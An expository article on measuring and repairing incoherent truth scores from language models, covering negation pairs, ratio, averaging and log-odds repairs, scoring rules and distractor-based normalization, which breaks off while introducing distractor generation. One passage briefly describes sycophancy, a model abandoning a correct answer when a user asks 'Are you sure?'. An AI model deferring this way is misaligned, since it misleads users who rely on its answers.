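# Normalizing a language model's truth scores across a claim and its alternatives

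## Truth scores and why they should add up to one

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. When the text is a question about whether a statement is true, the probability of "Yes" is a rough measure of how likely the statement is, according to the model. This probability is called the statement's truth score. Engineers use truth scores to flag doubtful claims or to decide when to send a case to a human.

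A language model may give truth scores that each look reasonable alone but cannot all be right together. For example, it may give 0.8 to both a claim and its denial, or give scores totaling 2 to four answers of which only one can be correct. A common fix is joint normalization, which scores the claim and its rivals (together called the alternatives) and rescales the scores so that they sum to one.

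### How to read a truth score

The method goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of "(A)". They named this quantity P(True). Others ask for "Yes" or "No" instead. In the prompt of Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, the model sees the question, one candidate answer and an instruction to output only one of those two words. The researcher then looks at the probabilities for the next token and computes

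P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Dividing by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" corrects for the probability that the model always puts on other tokens. If the model puts 0.54 on "Yes", 0.36 on "No" and 0.10 on everything else, P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60.

"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens, so Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, added up all the variants among the 100 most likely tokens before dividing. Usually, little of the probability goes to words other than the answers. With Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the answer words took a median of 97%. But when the question asked whether one of two labels applied ("either X or Y"), nearly a third of the readings had less than 80% on the answer words, which makes the ratio between them less reliable.

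Some companies do not release token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead asked the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and measured how often it answered "True". Ten samples give a score in steps of 0.1, which is coarse but usable.

This arithmetic guarantees only that "Yes" and "No" sum to one as answers to the same question. If "Yes" gets 0.60 as the answer to "Is the claim true?", "No" gets 0.40. But if the model is asked in a new prompt whether the claim is *not* true, it computes new probabilities, and the new "Yes" could be 0.40 or another value, such as 0.75. P(True) and joint normalization are easy to confuse because both divide by a sum, but only joint normalization constrains how scores for different claims relate.

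### The two sum rules

Probability theory constrains that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the basic axioms for statements: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities.

A claim and its negation are incompatible, and "the claim or its negation" is a logical truth, so their probabilities must sum to 1.

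For more than two alternatives, the argument requires them to be exclusive, meaning that at most one can be true, and exhaustive, meaning that at least one must be. Exactly one alternative is then true, so the probabilities sum to 1. If the alternatives are exclusive but not exhaustive, the sum can correctly be less than 1, because the omitted possibilities account for the rest, but it cannot exceed 1. If they are exhaustive but overlap, the sum can correctly exceed 1.

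These examples each violate one rule. Li and colleagues describe a system that assigns 0.7 to the statement that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 to the denial of that statement, for a sum of 1.3. Wang and Stengel-Eskin imagine a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan and assigns 0.6 to a birth year of 1980 and 0.6 to 1990. A person has only one birth year, so the sum of 1.2 is already too high, even without counting other years.

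The classical argument that degrees of belief in a statement and its negation should add up to one is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. The agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1.00 and loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call degrees of belief that permit one incoherent. Critics of the argument point out that the agent can decline to bet.

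Software that acts on truth scores can't so easily decline, and the harm is plainer. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system in Li and colleagues' example accepts the claim if a programmer phrased the question positively and rejects it if the programmer phrased it negatively. Nobody looking at one question at a time would notice that the outcome depends on the wording.

Recent models still show this kind of incoherence. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models broke the rules systematically, in ways that resembled human subjects' errors. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 models and found that the rule for negations was in the group of laws they broke most. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examined a related law, under which the probability of an event must equal its average over the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance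 is. Seven frontier models differed about 4.5-fold in how closely they followed this law, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the answer was wrong.

A model's scores can sum to more or less than one. Li and colleagues took 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked about each label in a separate question. For instance, the labels could be that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the three scores summed to 1.14 on average and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose scores were read from its "yes" and "no" tokens, the average sum was 0.71.

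### Leaning and suggestibility

One explanation is that models lean toward "yes". People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, and a model trained on human writing might plausibly have picked up the same tendency. Because the lean raises the score of every alternative, the total excess grows with the number of alternatives. Jev's average score for a single label was 0.380, which is 0.047 more than the one third that coherence requires. Over three labels, that excess adds up to the 0.14 above.

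Language models differ, though, in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took classification questions with two named options and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, all five models gave the answer corresponding to "no" between 31% and 203% more often after the rephrasing. When Braun instead asked whether the model *disagreed*, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still moved toward "no", so the bias was toward the word itself. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". They subtracted each model's accuracy where "No" was right from its accuracy where "Yes" was right, so a model that always answers "Yes" would get +1. The results ran from +0.84 for a very small Qwen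 model to −0.66 for a small Gemma model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 at −0.25. Most models do lean one way, but the direction has to be measured for each model.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who normalize over rival answers that the model itself generates, propose a different cause, suggestibility. A model that has little knowledge of a topic tends to accept a claim just because someone presents it. They liken this to sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user, for example by abandoning a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?". Unlike a bias toward one word, suggestibility should vary with the topic and be worst where the model has the least knowledge. To test this, they had a small model, Qwen3-8B, score ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The mean and median totals were higher on the questions that the model had answered wrongly. However,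 many of those questions had totals near zero, so a model that lacks knowledge does not always accept the claims it is given.

They point out, in the model's defence, that someone who asks "Was it 1980?" may have a reason to mention 1980, so the question itself makes that year slightly more likely. On this view, the two scores of 0.6 rest on different evidence and don't strictly contradict each other. But this doesn't help someone who wants one set of probabilities over birth years and mentioned 1980 only because it was next on a list.

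### The repair in one formula

Call the sum of the raw truth scores over all the alternatives the total. Joint normalization replaces each score by its share:

share = score / total.

Suppose one of four candidate birth years is right. Asked about each year separately, the model gives 0.6 to 1980, 0.6 to 1990, 0.5 to 1985 and 0.3 to 1977. These scores add up to 2.0, and dividing each by that total gives 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. The model looked fairly confident in 1980 and 1990, but their normalized scores are only slightly above the 0.25 expected from a guess among four. When the total is below one, as it was on average for Qwen3.8-27B, dividing by it raises the scores.

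Wang and Stengel-Eskin explicitly assume that, for a given set of alternatives, the model's bias multiplies every underlying probability by roughly the same factor. Because the underlying probabilities sum to one, the raw scores then sum to that factor, and dividing by their total removes the bias. If the bias adds a constant instead, division only partly corrects it. For example, adding 0.1 to underlying probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives raw scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing these by their total gives about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, which sum to one but are still too close together.

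### Three measures of a score

The literature relies on three numbers to measure whether the repair helps. Each compares scores with the truth over a collection of answers. The table gives three invented sets of scores for six answers, three correct and three wrong, each to a different question.

| Answer | Correct? | Rough scores | Constant scores | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
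| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | no | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.285 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Scores are calibrated when they match how often claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims scored 0.7 are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from this. To compute it, we group answers with similar scores into bins, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Among the rough scores, two of the three answers scored 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.233, and one of the three scored 0.6 is right, a gap of 0.267, so the ECE is 0.25.

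The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between each score and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. Under the rough scores, the squared difference is 0.01 for answer 1 and 0.81 for answer 3, where the model is confidently wrong.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. With the rough scores, the correct answer scores higher in four pairs, ties in four and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is (4 + 2)/9, or 0.67. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so halving every score would not change it.

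The constant scores show why one measure is not enough. Half the answers are correct and every score is 0.5, so calibration is perfect and ECE is zero. But the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. Tian and colleagues give the same warning about a system that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence. The constant scores even have a better Brier score than the inflated ones, which separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Calibration and AUROC can also change by different amounts in real data. When Kadavath and colleagues put more solved examples into the prompt, P(True) became better calibrated, with less effect on its AUROC.

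Papers also define their metrics differently, so small differences in ECE between them are meaningless. Wang and Stengel-Eskin divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under a curve of accuracy against the proportion of questions answered, not AUROC.

Joint normalization can change all three measures. It never changes the order of the alternatives within one question, because it divides all their scores by the same total. But totals differ between questions, so it can change the order of answers to different questions. Suppose each rough score comes from a question whose total is 1, except for answer 3, where a rival also scored 0.9 and the total is 1.8. Normalization lowers answer 3's score from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves the other five unchanged. AUROC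 rises from 0.67 to 0.89, the Brier score falls from 0.285 to 0.19, and ECE happens to stay at 0.25.

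## Repairing the scores of a claim and its negation

The simplest set of alternatives is a claim and its negation, because nobody has to think up rival answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the negation of the claim.
2. Ask the model about each statement in its own prompt, with the same instructions and background text, and read P(True) each time.
3. Combine the two scores into one probability for the claim.

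Recalibrating each score separately can't replace this repair. Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that common ways of lowering calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged.

Separate prompts are safer because some models' answers to one question depend on the other questions in the same request. Feng found this in two of 21 models. With one of them, Bespoke-Nimble-9B, just reordering the questions changed the probability of one answer by more than 0.9 in the worst case.

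### Writing the negation

The easiest way to negate a claim is to put "It is false that" in front of it. A program can do this to any claim, and the result is always an exact negation. The alternative is a natural opposite, such as "The invoice is unpaid" for "The invoice is paid". It reads more like ordinary text, but a person or a model has to write it and can easily get it wrong. For example, "The parcel arrived late" is not the negation of "The parcel arrived on time", because the parcel may never have arrived. The negation of "All the samples were contaminated" is "At least one sample was clean", not the stronger claim "No sample was contaminated".

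JevBench, the benchmark by Feng, compares the two kinds of wording. It contains 240 invented cases from twelve fields, such as customer support, finance and logistics. Each case has a text of about 180 words and 8 to 12 questions about it. Feng kept the text fixed, changed the question in a way that should have a known effect on the probabilities, and checked whether the model's answers were consistent. The benchmark has 50 such checks, and the main results use 24 tests of each. A test passes if the answers miss the required relation by no more than 0.05. For example, scores of 0.80 for a question and 0.25 for its negation just pass, because they sum to 1.05 instead of 1.

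Five of the checks compare an event with its negation. The table gives the share of tests that passed.

| Check | Average over 21 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and templated negation | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Question and natural opposite | 42.5% | 83.3% |
| "A and B" and its negation | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| An option's score in a list, and the question whether it is *not* that option | 5.6% | 62.5% |
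| A level's score on a scale, and the question whether it is *not* that level | 6.0% | 16.7% |

No model passed more than 32.5% of the tests in this group. Models passed about six times as often when the negation was worded as a natural opposite as when it used a template, such as one asking whether "yes" would be a false answer to the original question. In 87% of the 468 failures with templates, the scores for the question and its negation were both above or both below one half, so the model in effect gave the same answer to both. This happened in 51% of failures with natural opposites.

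Badly written opposites probably explain little of this. A language model proposed the opposites for the benchmark, and models rejected about half of them in two rounds of checking, leaving 168. Another model examined ten of these and judged them all valid.

The 21 models Feng tested are fairly small, and their developers built them to return probabilities over fixed answers. General-purpose chat models, which Feng did not test, may handle negation better. A low pass rate also doesn't mean that a model lacks knowledge, since 14 of the models answered between 82% and 89% of the original questions correctly. A program could even pass all the tests in the first three rows of the table without any knowledge, by ignoring the text and giving every yes/no question a score of 0.5.

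Natural opposites are therefore worth the extra work, at least for models like these. If a claim has several parts, it is usually better to split it and score each part separately. The negation of "A and B" can be posed as "Is it not the case that both A and B hold?" or "Does at least one of A and B fail to hold?" These questions are logically equivalent, but the models gave them matching scores in only 39.5% of tests.

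### Three formulas

Let p be the truth score of the claim and q the truth score of its negation. There are three natural ways to combine them:

- the ratio: p / (p + q)
- the average: (p + 1 − q) / 2
- the log-odds formula: (logit p − logit q) / 2, converted back into a probability

The ratio is the joint normalization defined in the previous section. The average treats 1 − q as a second estimate of the claim's probability and takes the mean of the two estimates. The log-odds formula takes the mean of their logits instead. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0.5 (odds of 1), large and negative when p is near 0, and large and positive when p is near 1.

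Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the claim and 0.8 to its negation. The ratio is 0.9 / 1.7, or 0.53. The average is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.55. For the log-odds formula, the odds are 9 and 4, so the logits are 2.20 and 1.39. Half their difference is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60.

All three results are above 0.5 because p is larger than q. If p and q are equal, all three formulas give 0.5. So if the word "not" has no effect on the model's score, the repaired score is 0.5 whatever information the model has about the claim. The template failures in JevBench suggest that something close to this is common. The raw scores are worth keeping because a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 suggests that the model has no information about the claim, while a pair at 0.95 and 0.95 suggests that something went wrong with the question.

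The ratio's distance from 0.5 is the average's distance from 0.5 divided by the total, p + q. The ratio is therefore closer to 0.5 than the average when the total is above one, as here, and farther from it when the total is below one. For example, raw scores of 0.3 and 0.1 give an average of 0.60 but a ratio of 0.75.

### The bias that each formula removes

Each formula exactly corrects one kind of bias. Suppose the model's underlying probability is P for the claim and 1 − P for its negation.

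If a bias multiplies both by the same factor, the ratio gives back P, as the previous section showed.

If a bias adds the same amount c to both scores, the raw scores are P + c for the claim and 1 − P + c for its negation. Averaging the claim's score with one minus the negation's score cancels c and leaves P.

The logit of 1 − P is minus the logit of P. If a bias adds the same amount b to both logits, the raw logits are logit P + b and −logit P + b, and half their difference is logit P.

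The table starts from underlying probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, applies each bias in turn and then tries all three repairs.

| Bias | Raw scores | Ratio | Average | Log-odds formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply both scores by 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Add 0.15 to both scores | 0.95 and 0.35 | 0.73 | **0.80** | 0.86 |
| Multiply both odds by 4 | 0.94 and 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.72 | **0.80** |

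The wrong formula can give a result that is off by 0.15, and we can't tell which formula is right from one pair of scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 could come from probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 multiplied by 1.7, from 0.55 and 0.45 with 0.35 added, or from 0.6 and 0.4 with their odds multiplied by 6.

The log-odds formula has two advantages when the scores come from token probabilities. First, a shift in log-odds always keeps a probability between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1.7 or adding 0.35 can't work for every claim, because a probability of 0.9 would become 1.53 or 1.25. Second, a constant bias toward one word would produce the same kind of shift. The odds of P(True) are P(Yes) / P(No), so a model that always inflates "Yes" relative to "No" by the same proportion multiplies the odds of every statement by the same number, which shifts the log-odds by a constant.

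Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) report a result consistent with this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They had models choose between two labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Normally, the prediction is the label with the higher logit. They instead predicted the positive label only when its logit exceeded the other by a fixed margin, set for each dataset so that half the predictions were positive. This raised accuracy by about 5% on average. The margin is a shift in log-odds. They estimated it from a whole dataset with balanced labels, whereas the log-odds formula estimates a new shift from each pair.

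The average has a separate justification when the scores are counts. Suppose an engineer can't see token probabilities and asks each question ten times. The model answers "True" nine times for the claim and eight times for the negation. Nine answers to the first question and two to the second favour the claim, which makes 11 of 20, or 0.55, the same as the average. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, proved a general theorem about estimates based on counts, which gives this pooled frequency for a claim and its negation. But the theorem assumes that the counts differ from the underlying probabilities only by chance, and chance would rarely make the two scores add up to as much as 1.7, as they do here.

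Counts also cause a problem for the log-odds formula, because ten identical answers give a score of exactly 0 or 1, whose logit is infinite. The usual remedy is to limit scores to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, but the choice of limits affects the result.

With several wordings of the claim and its negation, the average and the ratio can use the mean score on each side, and the log-odds formula can use the mean logit. Because models respond so differently to templates and natural opposites, averaging at least makes the result depend less on one choice of words.

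### What the average guarantees

The average has an attractive property: it always lowers the summed squared error of the two scores unless they already add up to one.

Suppose the claim is true, so the ideal scores are 1 and 0. The raw scores miss by a = 1 − p and b = q, and their summed squared error is a² + b². After the repair, the claim's score is (p + 1 − q) / 2 and the negation's score is one minus that. Both now miss by (a + b) / 2, so the summed squared error is (a + b)² / 2. The reduction is

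a² + b² − (a + b)² / 2 = (a − b)² / 2 = (p + q − 1)² / 2.

If the claim is false, the misses are a = p and b = 1 − q, and the same algebra gives the same reduction, so we can calculate it without knowing whether the claim is true. For raw scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the reduction is 0.7² / 2, or 0.245. The summed error falls from 0.65 to 0.405 if the claim is true and from 0.85 to 0.605 if it is false.

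This is less surprising when p and q are plotted as a point in a square. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 0), where the claim is true, to (0, 1), where it is false. Averaging moves the point perpendicularly onto this diagonal. By Pythagoras, its squared distance to each corner falls by the square of the distance it moved.

The guarantee covers only the sum of the two squared errors, so the error on the claim alone can rise. If the claim is true, its raw score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and the repaired score of 0.55 has a squared error of about 0.20. The negation's squared error falls from 0.64 to about 0.20, so the sum still falls, but someone who wanted only a score for the claim is worse off. Averaging moves each score's distance from its correct value to the mean of the two original distances, so the claim's score improves exactly when the negation's raw score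 was more accurate than the claim's.

This matters because models seem to answer negated questions less reliably. The models in JevBench answered most of the original questions correctly but often gave the same answer to the templated negation. In those cases, the repair mixes a good score with a bad one.

In forecasting, too, making a model's answers more consistent may not make them more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on questions about future events and on logically related questions, including negations. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. The team then built a forecaster that repaired a model's answer by making it consistent with its answers to related questions. It became more consistent on the kinds of relation used in the repair, but not on others, and its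 forecasts did not become more accurate. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the summed error over all the related questions.

The ratio can increase even the summed squared error. Suppose the model gives 0.02 to a claim and 0 to its negation, and the claim is false. The raw error is 0.02² + 1², or about 1.00. Dividing both scores by their total of 0.02 gives 1 and 0, which are both completely wrong, and the error rises to 2.00. The average gives 0.51 and 0.49, with an error of 0.52. A very low total means that the model scored both statements as almost certainly false, and the ratio can turn a tiny difference between those scores into certainty.

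### Which scoring rule suits each formula

The guarantee for the average is a special case of a theorem about scoring rules. A scoring rule gives each score a penalty that depends on whether the statement is true. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65, so reporting the true belief is better. Under absolute error, the same reports have expected penalties of 0.48 and 0.47, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating and the rule isn't proper.

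Predd and colleagues proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of scores there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whichever statements turn out to be true. No coherent set can be improved on in this way. Their proof generalizes the picture of the square. Each proper rule defines its own measure of distance between sets of scores, and the better set is normally the coherent one nearest to the raw scores by that measure. Hess and Levine restate the theorem to show that the penalty falls by at least that distance.

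The theorem assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each statement. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends it to a much wider class of penalties.

Different rules measure distance differently, so they lead to different repairs. Each of the three formulas finds the nearest coherent pair under one rule.

| Formula | Penalty for score x if the statement is true | Penalty if it is false | Reduction for scores 0.9 and 0.8 |
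|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1 − x)² | x² | 0.245 |
| Log-odds formula | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) | 0.693 |
| Ratio | x − 1 − ln x | x | 0.169 |

The penalties are in different units, so the reductions in the last column can't be compared with each other. But each reduction is the same whether the claim is true or false.

The average suits squared error, and so the Brier score. The log-odds formula suits the logarithmic score, another common measure, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. Paleka and colleagues derived the size of its guaranteed improvement:

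−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

They interpret this as the profit that a trader could be sure of making by betting against the two scores. The formula is more sensitive to incoherence when scores are near 0 or 1. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1, and scores of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. Squared error treats them alike, but the formula gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. This seems reasonable, because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

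The scoring rule that suits the ratio is proper but asymmetric. The penalty for giving a false statement a score of 1 is only 1, while the penalty for giving a true statement a score of 0 is infinite. Under this rule, the ratio reduces the total penalty by t − 1 − ln t, where t is the total of the two scores. In the earlier example, with the negation scored 0.001 instead of 0 to avoid infinite penalties, if the claim is false, the ratio lowers the total penalty from 5.93 to 3.04 but raises the summed squared error from 1.00 to 1.81. The ratio is therefore guaranteed to improve a measure, but one that few people would choose to report.

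An engineer therefore has a reason to use the average if the scores will be judged by squared error, and the log-odds formula if they will be judged by the logarithmic score. The likely shape of the bias can favor a different choice. By the theorem, matching the formula to the scoring rule reduces the total penalty whatever the bias, while a formula chosen by correctly guessing the bias recovers the underlying probability exactly.

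### More than two options

All three formulas extend to any number of exclusive and exhaustive options. The ratio formula divides each score by the total. The averaging formula subtracts one from the total, divides the result by the number of options, and subtracts that amount from each score. With two options scored 0.9 and 0.8, the total exceeds one by 0.7, and subtracting 0.35 from each score gives 0.55 and 0.45, as before. The log-odds formula adds the same number to every logit, chosen so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. Hess and Levine show that this is the repair that suits the logarithmic score. With more than two options, there is generally no simple formula for that number, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error.

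For three options with raw scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 1.8.

| Raw score | Ratio | Subtraction | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Subtraction removes 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, from each score. The log-odds shift divides the odds of each option by about 4.5, and its column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. All three repairs keep the options in the same order, but the leading option's probability ranges from half to two thirds, depending on the repair.

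Subtraction can produce negative numbers. With raw scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, subtracting 0.27 from each leaves the last option at −0.17. Setting that option to zero and repeating the subtraction on the others gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The guarantee for squared error still holds. When no score would become negative, squared error for n options falls by (total − 1)² / n.

The formulas differ most for long lists with a low total. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to one of ten options and 0.01 to each of the other nine, for a total of 0.39. The ratio raises the leading option to 0.77, and the log-odds shift raises it to 0.64. Subtraction, which here means adding 0.061 to every score, raises it only to 0.36 and raises each of the other nine from 0.01 to 0.07. If the low scores reflect real knowledge that those nine options are wrong, subtraction loses much of that knowledge, and the ratio and the log-odds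 shift look more sensible, even for someone who cares about squared error.

Most work on joint normalization uses the ratio, sometimes with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the scores before the division. The ratio is simple, never produces a negative number and leaves a score of zero at zero. The guarantees for all three repairs require exactly one option to be true. A claim and its negation always meet this condition, but a list of answers may not, and the guarantees can fail if every listed answer is wrong.

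### Averaging over contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues used the average in a method that relies on a language model's internal state instead of its answers. They wrote out each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and called the two texts a contrast pair. The model turns each text into a long list of internal numbers, and they trained a probe, a simple formula that converts those numbers into a probability that the text is true.

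The training used no correct answers. It rewarded the probe only for giving the two texts in a pair probabilities that added up to one, and for making one of those probabilities close to zero. The second condition is necessary because a probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy the first. Since the probabilities still didn't sum exactly to one after training, Burns and colleagues used the average of p and 1 − q, or (p + 1 − q) / 2, as the final score for "Yes", where p is the probability of the "Yes" text and q is the probability of the "No" text.

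The penalty for breaking the sum rule was (p + q − 1)², which is exactly twice the improvement that the average guarantees. Hess and Levine point out that other scoring rules would give other penalties, and they propose training probes on larger sets of related statements. They think something should be called a "belief" only if it obeys the laws of probability across many connected claims.

Over ten datasets and five models, the probe, which is trained without correct answers, was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their lean toward one label. But coherence alone can't identify the truth, because a probe that gives every true statement a low score and every false one a high score is just as coherent. In their tests, Burns and colleagues counted whichever direction was more accurate. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*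 (2024) adds that the property the probe finds may not be the model's knowledge, since any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy the training conditions.

### Comparing the likelihood of one claim under two headings

A more recent method avoids writing the negation. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured how likely the model was to produce the claim after the heading "The following statement is factually true:" and again with "factually false" in the heading. Their score, Contrastive Factual Evidence, is the log of the first likelihood minus the log of the second. A positive score means the model is more likely to produce the claim after the "true" heading.

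By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a claim is true equal this kind of difference plus the log-odds that a typical claim in the collection is true. Srey and colleagues therefore add a term for the proportion of true claims and convert the result into a probability. They also divide the difference by the number of tokens in the claim and average over five pairs of headings.

Like the log-odds formula, this method uses subtraction to remove whatever the two measurements share. Suppose a claim has a log-likelihood of −42 under the "true" heading and −45 under the "false" heading. If it contained a rare name that lowered both values by 8, they would be −50 and −53, but the score, which is the difference between them, would still be 3.

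Srey and colleagues also give an upper limit for the calibration error. Suppose that the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and correlation r, and that the assumed proportion of true claims is right. The calibration error, which they define here as a root mean square, is then at most s√(1 − r) / (2√2). With s = 1, the limit is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9. They consider a high correlation plausible because the same model scores the same text both times, but this is an assumption.

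They tested the method on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, using 12 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table compares the method with P(True), averaged over all languages.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Contrasting the likelihoods | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

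The contrast matters, since each log-likelihood on its own had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.63. The method is better calibrated than P(True) and about as good at telling true statements from false ones. In English it was better on all three measures, with an AUROC of 0.778 against P(True)'s 0.744.

But the calibration is less impressive than it looks. About half the statements were true, so the best constant score would have been about 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25, and 0.241 is only slightly better. Dividing by the number of tokens is probably part of the reason. In the example above, it shrinks a difference of 3 to 0.3, which turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.57. ECE was lowest in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06, but AUROC there was only about 0.6. Srey and colleagues attribute this partly to scores that stay close to 0.5.

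Srey and colleagues did not compare their method with repairing the scores of a claim and its negation, so it is unclear which works better. Contrasting likelihoods doesn't require negating each claim, because the headings stay the same, but it does require the probability of every token in the claim, which many commercial services don't provide. It also requires a good estimate of the proportion of true claims. When Srey and colleagues varied that proportion but kept assuming that half the claims were true, ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the most extreme case. When they used the correct proportion, ECE fell to as little as 0.04.

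## Building the set of alternatives

The alternatives can be the claim's negation, the other options in a multiple-choice question, or distractors (plausible rival answers) that the model generates. The table shows how many truth scores each kind requires and what assumption it relies on.

| Source | Truth scores | Other work | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | Wording the negation | The model's score responds correctly to "not" |
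| n supplied options | n | None | Exactly one option is right |
| k generated distractors | k + 1 | Generating the distractors and checking them for overlap | The distractors exclude the claim and each other, and include every rival that the model would score highly |

Each truth score takes one short call. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, used jointly normalized scores to train small models to state their confidence more accurately. They compared each answer with the question's other options, or with four generated distractors if the question had no options. They counted six runs of the model per question, one to answer it and five to read the scores. Generating the distractors takes additional compute.

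The number of alternatives also limits how far joint normalization can lower a score. No rival can score above 1, so a claim with score p and k rivals keeps a share of at least p / (p + k). Suppose a model has no information about an actor and gives a score of 1 to any birth year and to its negation. Then 1980 gets a share of 0.5 against its negation, 0.25 against three other years and 0.1 against nine. When all the scores are equal, normalization treats the listed alternatives as equally likely. That is right for a guess on a four-option question. Comparing a claim only with its negation leaves out no possibility, but it gives 1980 a share of 0.5, which is far too high for one birth year among dozens.

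All three sources assume that the truth scores contain useful information. With Qwen 2.5-3B, Hedna and colleagues found that joint normalization gave an ECE of 0.257 at best, slightly worse than the 0.247 from the confidence the model stated with its answer.

### Generating distractors

Wang and Stengel-Eskin call their method Distractor-Normalized Coherence, or DINCo. It assumes that bias scales the scores of related claims by the same factor. They argue that related claims depend on the same small body of knowledge, so a model that lacks this knowledge should be about equally suggestible on all of them.

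To estimate the factor, DINCo needs the alternatives that the model would score highest. Finding them exactly would mean scoring every possible answer, so DINCo uses the answers that the model is most likely to generate. An engineer can get these answers in three ways, depending on how much access they have to the model.

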